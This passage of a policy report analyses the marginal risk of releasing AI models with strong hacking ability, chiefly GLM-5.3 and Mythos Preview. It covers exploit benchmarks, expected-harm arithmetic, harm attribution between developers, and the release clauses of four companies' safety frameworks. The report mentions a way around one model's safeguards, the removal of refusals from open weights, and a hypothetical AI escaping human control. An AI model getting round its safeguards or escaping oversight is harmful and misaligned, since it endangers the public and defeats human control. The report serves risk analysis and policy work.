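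These lags compare the models' full abilities, which CAISI measured in the closed American models by testing them with their filters switched off. A criminal would face those filters, so an open-weight model that trails by four months may already be more useful to them.

### Anthropic's comparison

The most direct comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded on September 29 that models similar to Mythos Preview had reached the public. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12.2%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

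On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. One exploit for a publicly known flaw cost $20.40. In another test, GLM-5.3 worked with a human expert for a day and needed less than an hour of the expert's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, much as it did in Epoch AI's test. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer.

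Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse were weak. They concluded that its release significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, while acknowledging that defenders can use it too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells access to models that compete with free ones. In a July article on Kimi K3, Lawfare, a site about law and national security, described capable open-weight models as a threat to the business of America's leading AI companies. It also repeated a claim from an Axios source close to the Trump administration that these companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

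The measurements do not depend on trusting Anthropic. CAISI, which sells no models, agrees that GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Its estimate of a four-month lag is also roughly consistent with GLM-5.3 being about as capable as a model from April. Z.ai, which competes with Anthropic, reports a similar level of ability, though it has its own reasons to advertise a powerful model.

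GLM-5.3 did less well on complete attacks than on single exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular gave it 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. However, succeeding at least once is a generous measure, and it is weak evidence of how reliably the model would perform against a real network with people defending it.

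### From "more or less fine" to a wave of disclosures

In the spring, several people had predicted severe consequences if hacking ability like Mythos Preview's spread. Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, later collected some of their statements. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if the model reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the fallout "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", with attackers able to exploit unknown flaws in essentially all software.

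Lambert had been skeptical of such warnings from the start. But he conceded in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that an open-weight model at this level was a more nuanced case than earlier scares, because the risk to computer systems was real and present.

On October 6, he said that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but that existing risk would have accelerated rather than suddenly jumped.

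Later that month, developers and researchers disclosed a large number of critical flaws in widely used software, including one known as PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. People began calling it "Black October". Reports of hacks also increased, and the specialists who respond to them were under strain. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had a major security incident, although Lambert points out that the industry has had large thefts for years, which makes it a poor indicator.

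Lambert reconsidered his claim on October 30. He still largely stood by it but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a costly and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting disaster. He now distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure, which was happening, and public infrastructure failing, which he did not think had happened.

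His narrower position is reasonable, but the original argument had a gap regardless of what happened in October. GLM-5.3's first month cannot show what would have happened if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. By late August, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and other strong models to find flaws. If the weights had been released in April, defenders would have started at the same time as the attackers. If their head start prevented attacks, the quiet September is partly evidence that the restriction worked.

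A month is also a short time. Criminal groups need time to build a new model into their operations, and victims may not discover a break-in for months. Blanco notes that Lambert himself expects a true answer to take years.

### Flaws, attacks and models

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different things as evidence of the same harm.

There is plenty of evidence that people are finding more software flaws. Anthropic says that participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 in critical software. Z.ai reports 2,436 in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old. A disclosure usually means that a defender found the flaw, which reduces risk if people install the fix quickly. But publishing a fix can also help attackers locate the flaw, as Epoch AI's browser test showed. The October wave of disclosures may therefore have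 reduced long-term risk while increasing the danger for a few weeks.

There is less evidence about attacks. Lambert mentions an increase in reported hacks but gives no count, and reports can rise because more people are looking. Even a real increase would not show that AI caused it, since attackers also had an unusual number of newly published flaws to exploit with older methods that same month.

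There is even less evidence linking attacks to open-weight models. According to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 as of October 6. Lambert also argued that the public information connecting AI to attacks mostly implicates closed models. That is true, but attacks using open-weight models may be underrepresented in the public record. If the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic would have seen nothing, and the victims might have had no way to tell which model was used, or whether one was used at all.

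Suppose hosted and open-weight models are used in equal numbers of attacks. If providers detect and report half of the attacks that use hosted models, and investigators can identify the model in one in 20 of the attacks that use open-weight models, there would be ten times as many reports about hosted models. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But one would expect few cases to be traced to open-weight models whether such attacks were rare or common.

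### The defenders' side

The best argument for Anthropic's restricted release is that it gave defenders time. Fasano and colleagues describe the 10,000 flaws found as a head start on attackers, and AISI also treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. But the benefit depends on how many of those flaws developers fixed before late August and how many users installed the fixes, neither of which can be inferred from the number found.

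The restriction also hurt defenders who were not invited. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the rule covered all foreign nationals and was so hard to comply with that Anthropic had to withdraw both products. Four days later, Z.ai published GLM-5.2, so for a time anyone could download a model that was strong at hacking while defenders had lost access to a stronger one.

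Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thought this was backward. Attackers who used a hosted model had to hide from its provider and risked leaving a record of their methods and targets. Saxe thought this had held them back, and that GLM-5.2 removed the obstacle because they could run it privately. He expected an underground market to form around such models, and thought attackers would probably automate much of their work before the end of the year.

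Even so, Saxe then argued for wider access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He reasons that attackers will have strong open-weight models whatever American companies do, so restricting hosted models mainly deprives defenders. He thinks hosted models should be widely available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he is more worried about the world's computer systems coming to depend on Chinese open-weight models.

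Saxe believes defenders can gain more from AI than attackers because there are far more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before releasing it. Saxe also argues that skilled attackers can already get into almost any organization, so a better model adds little to their chances. This last point is sound for the most skilled attackers, but it does not cover the much larger number of people who currently fail to break in.

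Another difficulty is that most of the weaknesses on Saxe's own list of what lets attackers in result from neglect. They include old software with known flaws, accounts protected only by a password, and staff with more access than they need. A model that finds new flaws does not make a small hospital install last year's updates, but it may well help an attacker exploit the flaws those updates would have fixed. A June article in Lawfare drew a more cautious conclusion, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to concentrate on improving security in public and private systems.

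Saxe's case for hosted models is stronger than his case for new open-weight ones, because a provider that gives defenders a strong hosted model can later withdraw access.

### What each framing would have predicted

An actor-relative assessment of GLM-5.2 in June would have compared, say, moderately skilled hackers with and without the model. It would probably have found that the model helped somewhat with routine work and little with the hardest exploits. This would have described the published model fairly, but it would not have predicted that training on the same base would more than double the exploit score within two months. The same method would have worked better on GLM-5.3, because it would have tested the model people could get. It could have shown whether the expert in Anthropic's test, who needed less than an hour of attention, was typical of users.

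Assessors considering the whole ecosystem would have asked in April how soon someone else would match Mythos Preview. AISI's earlier measurements already suggested it would take several months to a year. In June, they would have asked who might train GLM-5.2 further. The wider view was more useful on both questions, and the record supports this fairly clearly.

The wider framing was much less useful for predicting harm. Anthropic, Saxe and Lambert all consider the whole ecosystem, including defenders, yet they disagree about how dangerous the release was and what to do about it. They make different guesses about how fast attackers will adopt the models and how fast everyone else will repair their systems. An assessor using this framing has to include both speeds, but the framing doesn't provide estimates of either.

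The events up to October 30 count against the short-term versions of the most alarming forecasts. Two months after GLM-5.3's release, the turmoil was mostly confined to companies that run large digital services. The events cannot show whether open weights increased the number of successful attacks, or by how much. That would take evidence that is mostly missing, such as copies of the attackers' models recovered by investigators.

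Chmura's April forecast may be easier to check. She expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws over the following months, and security teams can count such attacks without knowing which model, if any, was involved. If the number of attacks rose after August by more than the number of newly published flaws, that would suggest exploits had become easier to build. The count still wouldn't show how much of the increase was due to GLM-5.3 and how much to the hosted models that improved over the same months.

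## Adding up risk over all actors

To predict how much harm a release such as GLM-5.3 will do, an assessor has to know how capable the model is and also estimate how many people will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed, and how much damage each success will do. Researchers have begun to combine such estimates, mostly for hacking, but the results are still too uncertain to settle a release decision.

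### A sum over groups of people

Expected harm is a sum with one term for each group of actors, such as novices or professional criminals:

Expected harm per year = (N₁ × P₁ × H₁) + (N₂ × P₂ × H₂) + …

N is the number of attempts a group makes in a year. P is the group's best possible chance of success per attempt, using everything available to it, including other models, tools and derivative models made by others. H is the average harm per success, in money or casualties. The marginal risk of a release is the total with the release minus the total without it.

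An uplift trial estimates only the change in P for one group. A release can also change N and H. N may rise if the release attracts people who would not otherwise have tried, or lets one person run many attacks at once. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that if AI agents carry out attacks on their own, the number of attempts may depend more on the agents' abilities than on the number of attackers. H can rise if attackers move on to larger victims.

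Test scores are a poor guide to N. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although a model that is easier to run or fine-tune might add more risk than its scores suggest.

Defense can lower all three numbers. Arrests reduce attempts, software fixes make them less likely to succeed, and backups limit the damage. A released model may help with some of these defenses, so the same release can both raise and lower the total risk.

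Adding the terms assumes that the groups don't affect each other. But a gang that steals login details may sell them to another that holds companies to ransom, so the first gang's success raises the second's chances. An assessor who leaves this out will probably underestimate how much a release raises the total risk.

### An invented example

Suppose novices attempt some kind of attack 1,000 times a year and succeed 0.1% of the time, while skilled actors attempt it 20 times and succeed 5% of the time. A developer then publishes a model's weights, and a specialist fine-tunes the model and shares the result with everyone. The last column assumes that better defense halves every success rate.

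| Group | Attempts per year | Before the release | With the derivative | With the derivative and better defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1%, or 1 success | 1%, or 10 successes | 0.5%, or 5 successes |
| Skilled actors | 20 | 5%, or 1 success | 7%, or 1.4 successes | 3.5%, or 0.7 successes |
| Total | 1,020 | 2 successes | 11.4 successes | 5.7 successes |

The derivative raises the skilled actors' success rate by two percentage points and the novices' by 0.9. But novices account for nine of the 9.4 extra successes because they make so many more attempts. An assessor who looked only at uplift would worry more about the skilled actors, who add far less to the total.

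That conclusion depends on every success doing the same harm. If a skilled actor's success does 100 times as much harm as a novice's, total harm rises from 101 units to 150, and skilled actors account for 40 of the 49 extra units.

Better defense halves the total to 5.7, still well above the original two successes. To get back to two, defenders would have to cut every success rate by about 82%. The number of successes the release added depends on why defense improved. If defenders improved because they had the new model, the release added 5.7 − 2 = 3.7 successes. If they would have improved anyway, there would have been only one success without the release, so it added 4.7.

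### Why a trial would probably miss the change

Suppose the developer foresees the derivative, builds it, and gives it to 100 novices while another 100 work without it. The expected number of successes is 1 with the derivative and 0.1 without it. In about a third of trials, nobody in either group would succeed. If nobody succeeded without the derivative, at least six people with it would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six or more would succeed in fewer than one trial in a thousand. To have an 80% chance of detecting this tenfold increase, the developer would need more than 1,000 people in each group, far more than the real uplift trials have recruited.

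Even if none of the 100 people with the model succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At 1,000 attempts a year, that would mean 30 successes, compared with one before the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A large enough trial could set a useful upper limit on the risk, but it would be very expensive if successes are rare.

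Automated tests are cheaper, but a few runs also leave wide uncertainty. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could be from about 3% to 56%. They want evaluators to fix the number of runs and the computing budget in advance, so that nobody can keep testing until they get the result they want.

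Researchers can also measure each step of an attack separately and multiply the results, but the errors multiply too. If they overestimate the chance of success at each of four steps by 20%, their estimate for the whole attack will be about twice the true figure.

### Which developer caused the harm?

In the invented example, the extra successes required both the developer's release and the specialist's work, so it isn't obvious how much harm to attribute to each. The same problem can arise between two developers. Suppose models A and B cause no harm separately but 10 units of harm a year together, because each has an ability the other lacks, and Company A releases its model first.

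If an assessor counts only the harm each release added at the time, A is responsible for none of it and B for all 10 units. If the companies had released their models in the opposite order, A would be responsible for all of the same harm.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the effect of timing by averaging each model's contribution over every possible order. Each model adds 10 units in one order and nothing in the other, so each is assigned (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5 units.

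These rules would encourage different behavior. Counting by order favors the company that goes first, because it never has to consider what others might later combine with its model. The second company has a strong reason to check for dangerous combinations. If A has published its weights, B is also the only company that can still prevent the harm. An equal split gives both companies a reason to think ahead, but it holds A partly responsible for a decision B made.

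Suppose A's model brings 3 units of benefit and B's brings 7, and a regulator charges the companies for harm. The best outcome is for only B to release its model, for a net benefit of 7. But if the regulator assigns harm by order of release and A goes first, A releases its model at no charge. B then holds back its better model to avoid a charge of 10, and the net benefit is only 3.

With an equal split, B will release its model whatever A does, because its benefit of 7 exceeds its charge of 5. If A foresees this, it won't publish its model, because its charge would exceed its benefit of 3. The net benefit is then 7. But if A has already published its model, B will still release its own, and the net benefit is 3 + 7 − 10 = 0.

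Counting by order is therefore the better guide to the current release decision, because it shows what that decision would change. An equal split seems better for sharing costs, such as compensation or extra defense, and it gives early developers a reason to plan for later models.

The Shapley value can also create bad incentives. If someone releases a duplicate of B that works equally well with A, the harm stays at 10, but A's share rises to 6.7 and the two copies get 1.7 each. Company B could therefore cut its own share from 5 to 3.3 by releasing the duplicate itself under another name. The method also needs an estimate of the harm from every possible combination of models, and ten models have 1,023 combinations.

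### When several parties make mistakes

Companies that host models and governments that regulate them also affect how much harm a release does. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

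Stephen Casper, a co-author of the paper, defines a major event as a terrorist incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that Casper expects the AI involved to be either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. The paper concludes that the choices AI companies and governments are making now will largely determine what happens.

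Risk can rise when several parties each rely on the others to prevent an attack. Suppose an attack can succeed only if a developer publishes a dangerous model, a hosting site leaves a modified copy online and a government fails to protect the target. If each party makes its mistake half the time, independently of the others, all three mistakes occur together one time in eight. But if each party becomes less careful because it relies on the other two, and makes its mistake 80% of the time, all three occur together about half the time.

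An equal split would assign each of the three parties a third of the harm, although any one of them could have prevented all of it. A party that spends only enough to cover its own share will therefore spend too little on prevention. Scenarios like the Belfer Center's can help identify such dependencies, but they are not evidence of how often the mistakes would coincide.

### Attempts to put in real numbers

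*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) was an early attempt to estimate these terms. It divided one scenario, an attack by cybercriminals on a large corporation, into six parts, from the number of attackers to the economic damage. It focused on writing malware because several benchmarks already tested coding.

In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended this approach to nine kinds of attack. The researchers used results from two hacking benchmarks and asked experts how an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty would change the number of attackers, the attempts each made, their chance of success and the damage. They then sampled repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual losses. The work was so slow that human experts covered only one scenario, a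 ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and each had to make 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated losses were higher with late-2025 AI than with little or no AI. In the other two they were lower, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline data supported. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI, so the results give no general reason to test only novices or only experts.

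The estimates were very uncertain. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in losses was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The largest disagreements were about N and H, which uplift trials don't measure, so better trials alone would not make the totals much more certain.

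The researchers also used Shapley values, but to divide the increase in risk among the four factors instead of among models. They found that no factor was the main driver in every scenario, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues estimated that hackers would do $67.9 billion more harm a year in total if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through an API. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. For other kinds of release, they multiply the $67.9 billion by a number representing how much easier or harder the model would be to misuse. The number is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

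The precision of $67.9 billion is misleading. The 90% interval for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the result is proportional to that cost, so it could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion even if every other input is held fixed. The researchers also chose the success rates, attack volumes and release multipliers themselves, as illustrations. They did not carry the uncertainty in these inputs through to the total.

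They also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of their total comes from phishing and other common attacks, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented three quarters of that part, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

They are most confident that a public API for such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year, a threshold taken from the definitions of catastrophic risk in California and New York law. This holds across their whole range for the cost of cybercrime. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of $500 billion, so almost anything that made cybercrime slightly easier would exceed it. The legal threshold also applies to a single incident, while their figure adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that releasing such a model would cause a catastrophe.

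For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate. The later stages of an attack, where the consequences could be greatest, have no widely accepted AI tests. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the success rate and the severity, and describes the likelihood of an increase in each with phrases such as "realistic possibility" instead of numbers. This avoids false precision, but nobody can add up the ratings or compare them with a limit.

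Another approach is to ask experts for the overall risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, whose combined estimate of the likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That category includes misuse, accidents, and AI systems acting against human intentions. The interval may look narrow because many experts answered, since intervals around a group's average usually narrow as more people answer, even if nobody has better information. An overall percentage also doesn't help a developer decide about one model.

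People can estimate risks without past disasters to draw on. For years, the US government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. Pricing these risks would help people compare assumptions, even if the prices were poor forecasts.

### Could any release pass?

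Critics of ecosystem-wide assessment can object that it has no natural limit, because almost any model could contribute to a disaster in combination with the right experts, equipment and other models. If developers had to consider every such combination, no model would pass the assessment, and a chemistry textbook would fail it too.

Marginal risk excludes many of these combinations because it counts only those in which the new model changes what somebody can do. For example, a state laboratory that can already make a weapon without the model has the same chance of success after the release, so it adds nothing to the marginal risk.

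Assessors can exclude more combinations by specifying limits on each group's budget, skill and time. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time horizon. An assessor might define one group as three people with undergraduate training, $50,000 and six months, and could then exclude any plan that requires a $5 million laboratory for that group. A richer group would have its own term in the sum, probably with far fewer attempts.

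Zhang wants developers to write these descriptions down before testing, as medical researchers do with their plans for analyzing a trial. That would stop a developer from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the results. The developer could still choose a weak one at the start, so somebody outside the company should review the choice.

The limits also have to allow for what a group can get from others, so assessors have to forecast what better-equipped people will give away. In the invented example, an assessor who considered only what novices could make for themselves would have left their success rate at 0.1%. It is also hard to set a time limit for open-weight models, because a group with only six months to work could start several years after the release, when better tools are available.

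Limiting the actors answers the claim that ecosystem-wide assessment is impossible in principle, but useful models may still fail in practice. When Anterola and colleagues compared their totals with a limit of $1 billion a year, the only kind of access that clearly passed for the most advanced models was use inside the developer's own company. To get below that limit, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level with a public API. The result is this strict mainly because the limit is low and benefits to defenders aren't counted, not because there are endless combinations to assess. More releases would pass if assessors subtracted the harm that defenders prevent with the model, or compared the limit with the damage from a single incident, as the California law does.

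## Which baseline release rules compare a model with

An assessor can't apply a limit on the risk a release may add without first choosing a baseline to measure from. In the invented break-in trial, the new model raised students' success rate by four percentage points over web search, but by only one point over an older model. If a developer refused to release any model that added more than two points, this model would fail when compared with web search but pass when compared with the older model.

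*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, calls the two choices pre-AI and post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

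A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, so an assessor can compare results from different years. It is getting harder to reproduce, though, because organizers can block AI tools during a trial but can't erase what recruits have already learned from chatbots. It also doesn't separate a new model's contribution from what older models had already made possible. A post-AI baseline does, and it is closer to the resources people have, but it changes with every release.

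### How small increases add up

Suppose that 20 releases each add 5% to the risk that exists at the time:

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

The total risk is then about 2.65 times its starting level, although no developer found an increase of more than 5%. An assessor who kept the original baseline would have seen the risk double by the fifteenth release. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

A limit measured from a post-AI baseline restricts how much risk each release can add, but not the number of releases. A developer whose new model would add 34% to the risk could instead release six successive versions that each add 5%. More developers also means more releases. If ten developers each add 1% a month, the risk more than triples in a year.

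These figures are invented, and real releases may not compound like this. Many models add almost no risk because better ones are already available, and defenses can improve between releases. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each of the 20 releases, it would end about 5% below where it began. In both cases, each developer would find a 5% increase over the current baseline, which doesn't reveal whether the baseline has been rising or falling.

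The workshop paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow with open weights, because developers who discover after 20 small increases that the total risk is unacceptable can withdraw only the hosted models.

### The case for comparing a model with what people already have

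Marginal risk became central to the debate over open weights largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues. In its framework, an assessor first identifies a specific threat, then works out how serious it already is without open models and what defenses exist. The assessor then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found existing research too thin to establish how much risk open models added, and they traced some disagreements to studies that had covered different steps. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on this framework when they judged different kinds of misuse separately.

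The basic reasoning is sound. If a model explains something that a library book explains equally well, withholding the model protects nobody.

Withholding a model that others already match can also do harm. Suppose a free open-weight model enables 100 break-ins a year. Publishing a second, equally capable model would add two, but defenders would use it to prevent five. Compared with a pre-AI baseline, the second model looks dangerous, because attackers with either model do far better than they could in 2023. But withholding it would result in three more break-ins a year than publishing it, and would deprive everyone else of its ordinary uses.

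This argument works best when nobody can withdraw the existing model and it is very similar to the new one. It is weaker when the existing model is hosted, because its provider could still restrict it. It is also weaker when the new model is cheaper or easier to use.

Companies add an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that some protections lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers could sustain a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards.

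These companies benefit from the conclusion, but that doesn't make it wrong. But Anthropic's own experience suggests that it has a limit. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of almost five months, so one developer's restraint can be useful while that developer is ahead, though it gains much less time once others have caught up.

### Why a competitor's model can be a poor excuse

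In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the research nonprofit GovAI accept marginal risk as a general method but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. They found that at least six of the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to such a comparison, openly or by implication.

A company that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival's model has to show that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Developers struggle to judge how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without determining whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company usually knows less about a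 rival's model, and the rival may keep some safeguards secret.

For misuse, the last step holds only if attackers know that the rival's model can help them, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. By late 2026, the first probably held for hacking, since the press had reported on what GLM-5.3 could do. The third still looks doubtful, because some pairs of models did much better than either model alone in tests by Jones and colleagues.

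Accidents add up more simply. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to one user in 100,000, a rival chatbot that does the same doesn't make anyone safer, and two such chatbots with separate users do twice as much harm as one. If each of two AI systems has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

A model's marginal risk can also be low because the existing risk is already high. Suppose several developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same disaster. The first adds 50 percentage points to the total risk, the second adds 25 and the third adds 12.5. The third developer is as reckless as the first, but its marginal risk is a quarter as large because the disaster was already 75% likely. For disasters of this kind, a limit on marginal risk gets easier to meet as the total risk rises.

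Other industries use relative standards too. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard becomes stricter as technology improves. If a company may instead follow its least careful competitor, the standard becomes looser whenever a competitor behaves badly. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

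They also see a legal risk, because a company that took precautions and later dropped them can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable. They compare the situation to that of a worker who develops cancer after working at several asbestos mines. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold each mining company liable for failing to protect the worker, even though exposure at the other mines would have caused the illness anyway.

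### What four companies allow

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' safety frameworks are voluntary and differ in key respects. Two relevant differences are how much a competitor's release can change a company's safeguards and whether the company considers combinations of models.

| Framework | Can a competitor's release relax safeguards? | Does it deal with combinations of models? |
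|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, on several conditions | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Competitors' models can help justify going ahead, with extra approval | Not specifically |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Yes, as one factor in accepting a risk | Scaffolds and other additions, but not misuse alongside a rival's model |
| Meta, February 2025 | In effect, because a model counts as critical only if the harm would not occur without it | Only indirectly, through the same test |

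OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

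That last condition offers little protection when the other model has open weights. People can remove such a model's refusals, so a hosted model could count as "more protective" with very modest safeguards. Most of the restraint therefore has to come from the judgment about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

OpenAI was still using this framework on September 1, 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026) had reported two weeks earlier, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework, so the clause may change.

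Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. From October 2024, the policy let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

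In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on competitors' models to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

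Competitors can also make Anthropic's rules stricter. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their overall protection, and to delaying its own work until it does. If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong safety argument. Both promises apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the promises apply.

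Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks from competitors' models. This would make risk creep easier to notice, but it doesn't set a point at which the company must stop.

Google DeepMind uses both baselines in one document. It defines its danger levels for misuse relative to "a baseline without generative AI", but it also considers the capabilities and protections of other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected. A model that reaches a critical level can therefore need weaker protections when such models are already public.

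Anthropic's policy has a similar structure. Its threshold for new biological weapons compares a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, but the decision can later take current competitors into account. Using both baselines is a reasonable compromise, because the fixed one ensures that a dangerous model is examined closely even if others already match it. This compromise doesn't prevent risk creep, though, since the final decision can still depend on the moving baseline.

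Meta's framework of February 2025 goes furthest in the other direction. A model reaches its critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two interchangeable models could each make a catastrophe possible, neither would reach the threshold, because the catastrophe could still occur with the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test.

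### Combinations are still mostly missing

Kaunismaa and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not mention protections against harmful combinations of models. Later versions have changed this only slightly.

Google DeepMind's April version requires tests to account for scaffolds, extra computing and other additions, so that they reflect the systems people will probably build with a model. In a passage about AI research, the company also expects faster progress to come from systems of several models rather than from one model alone. But the version does not require tests of whether a model becomes more dangerous when someone pairs it with another company's unguarded model.

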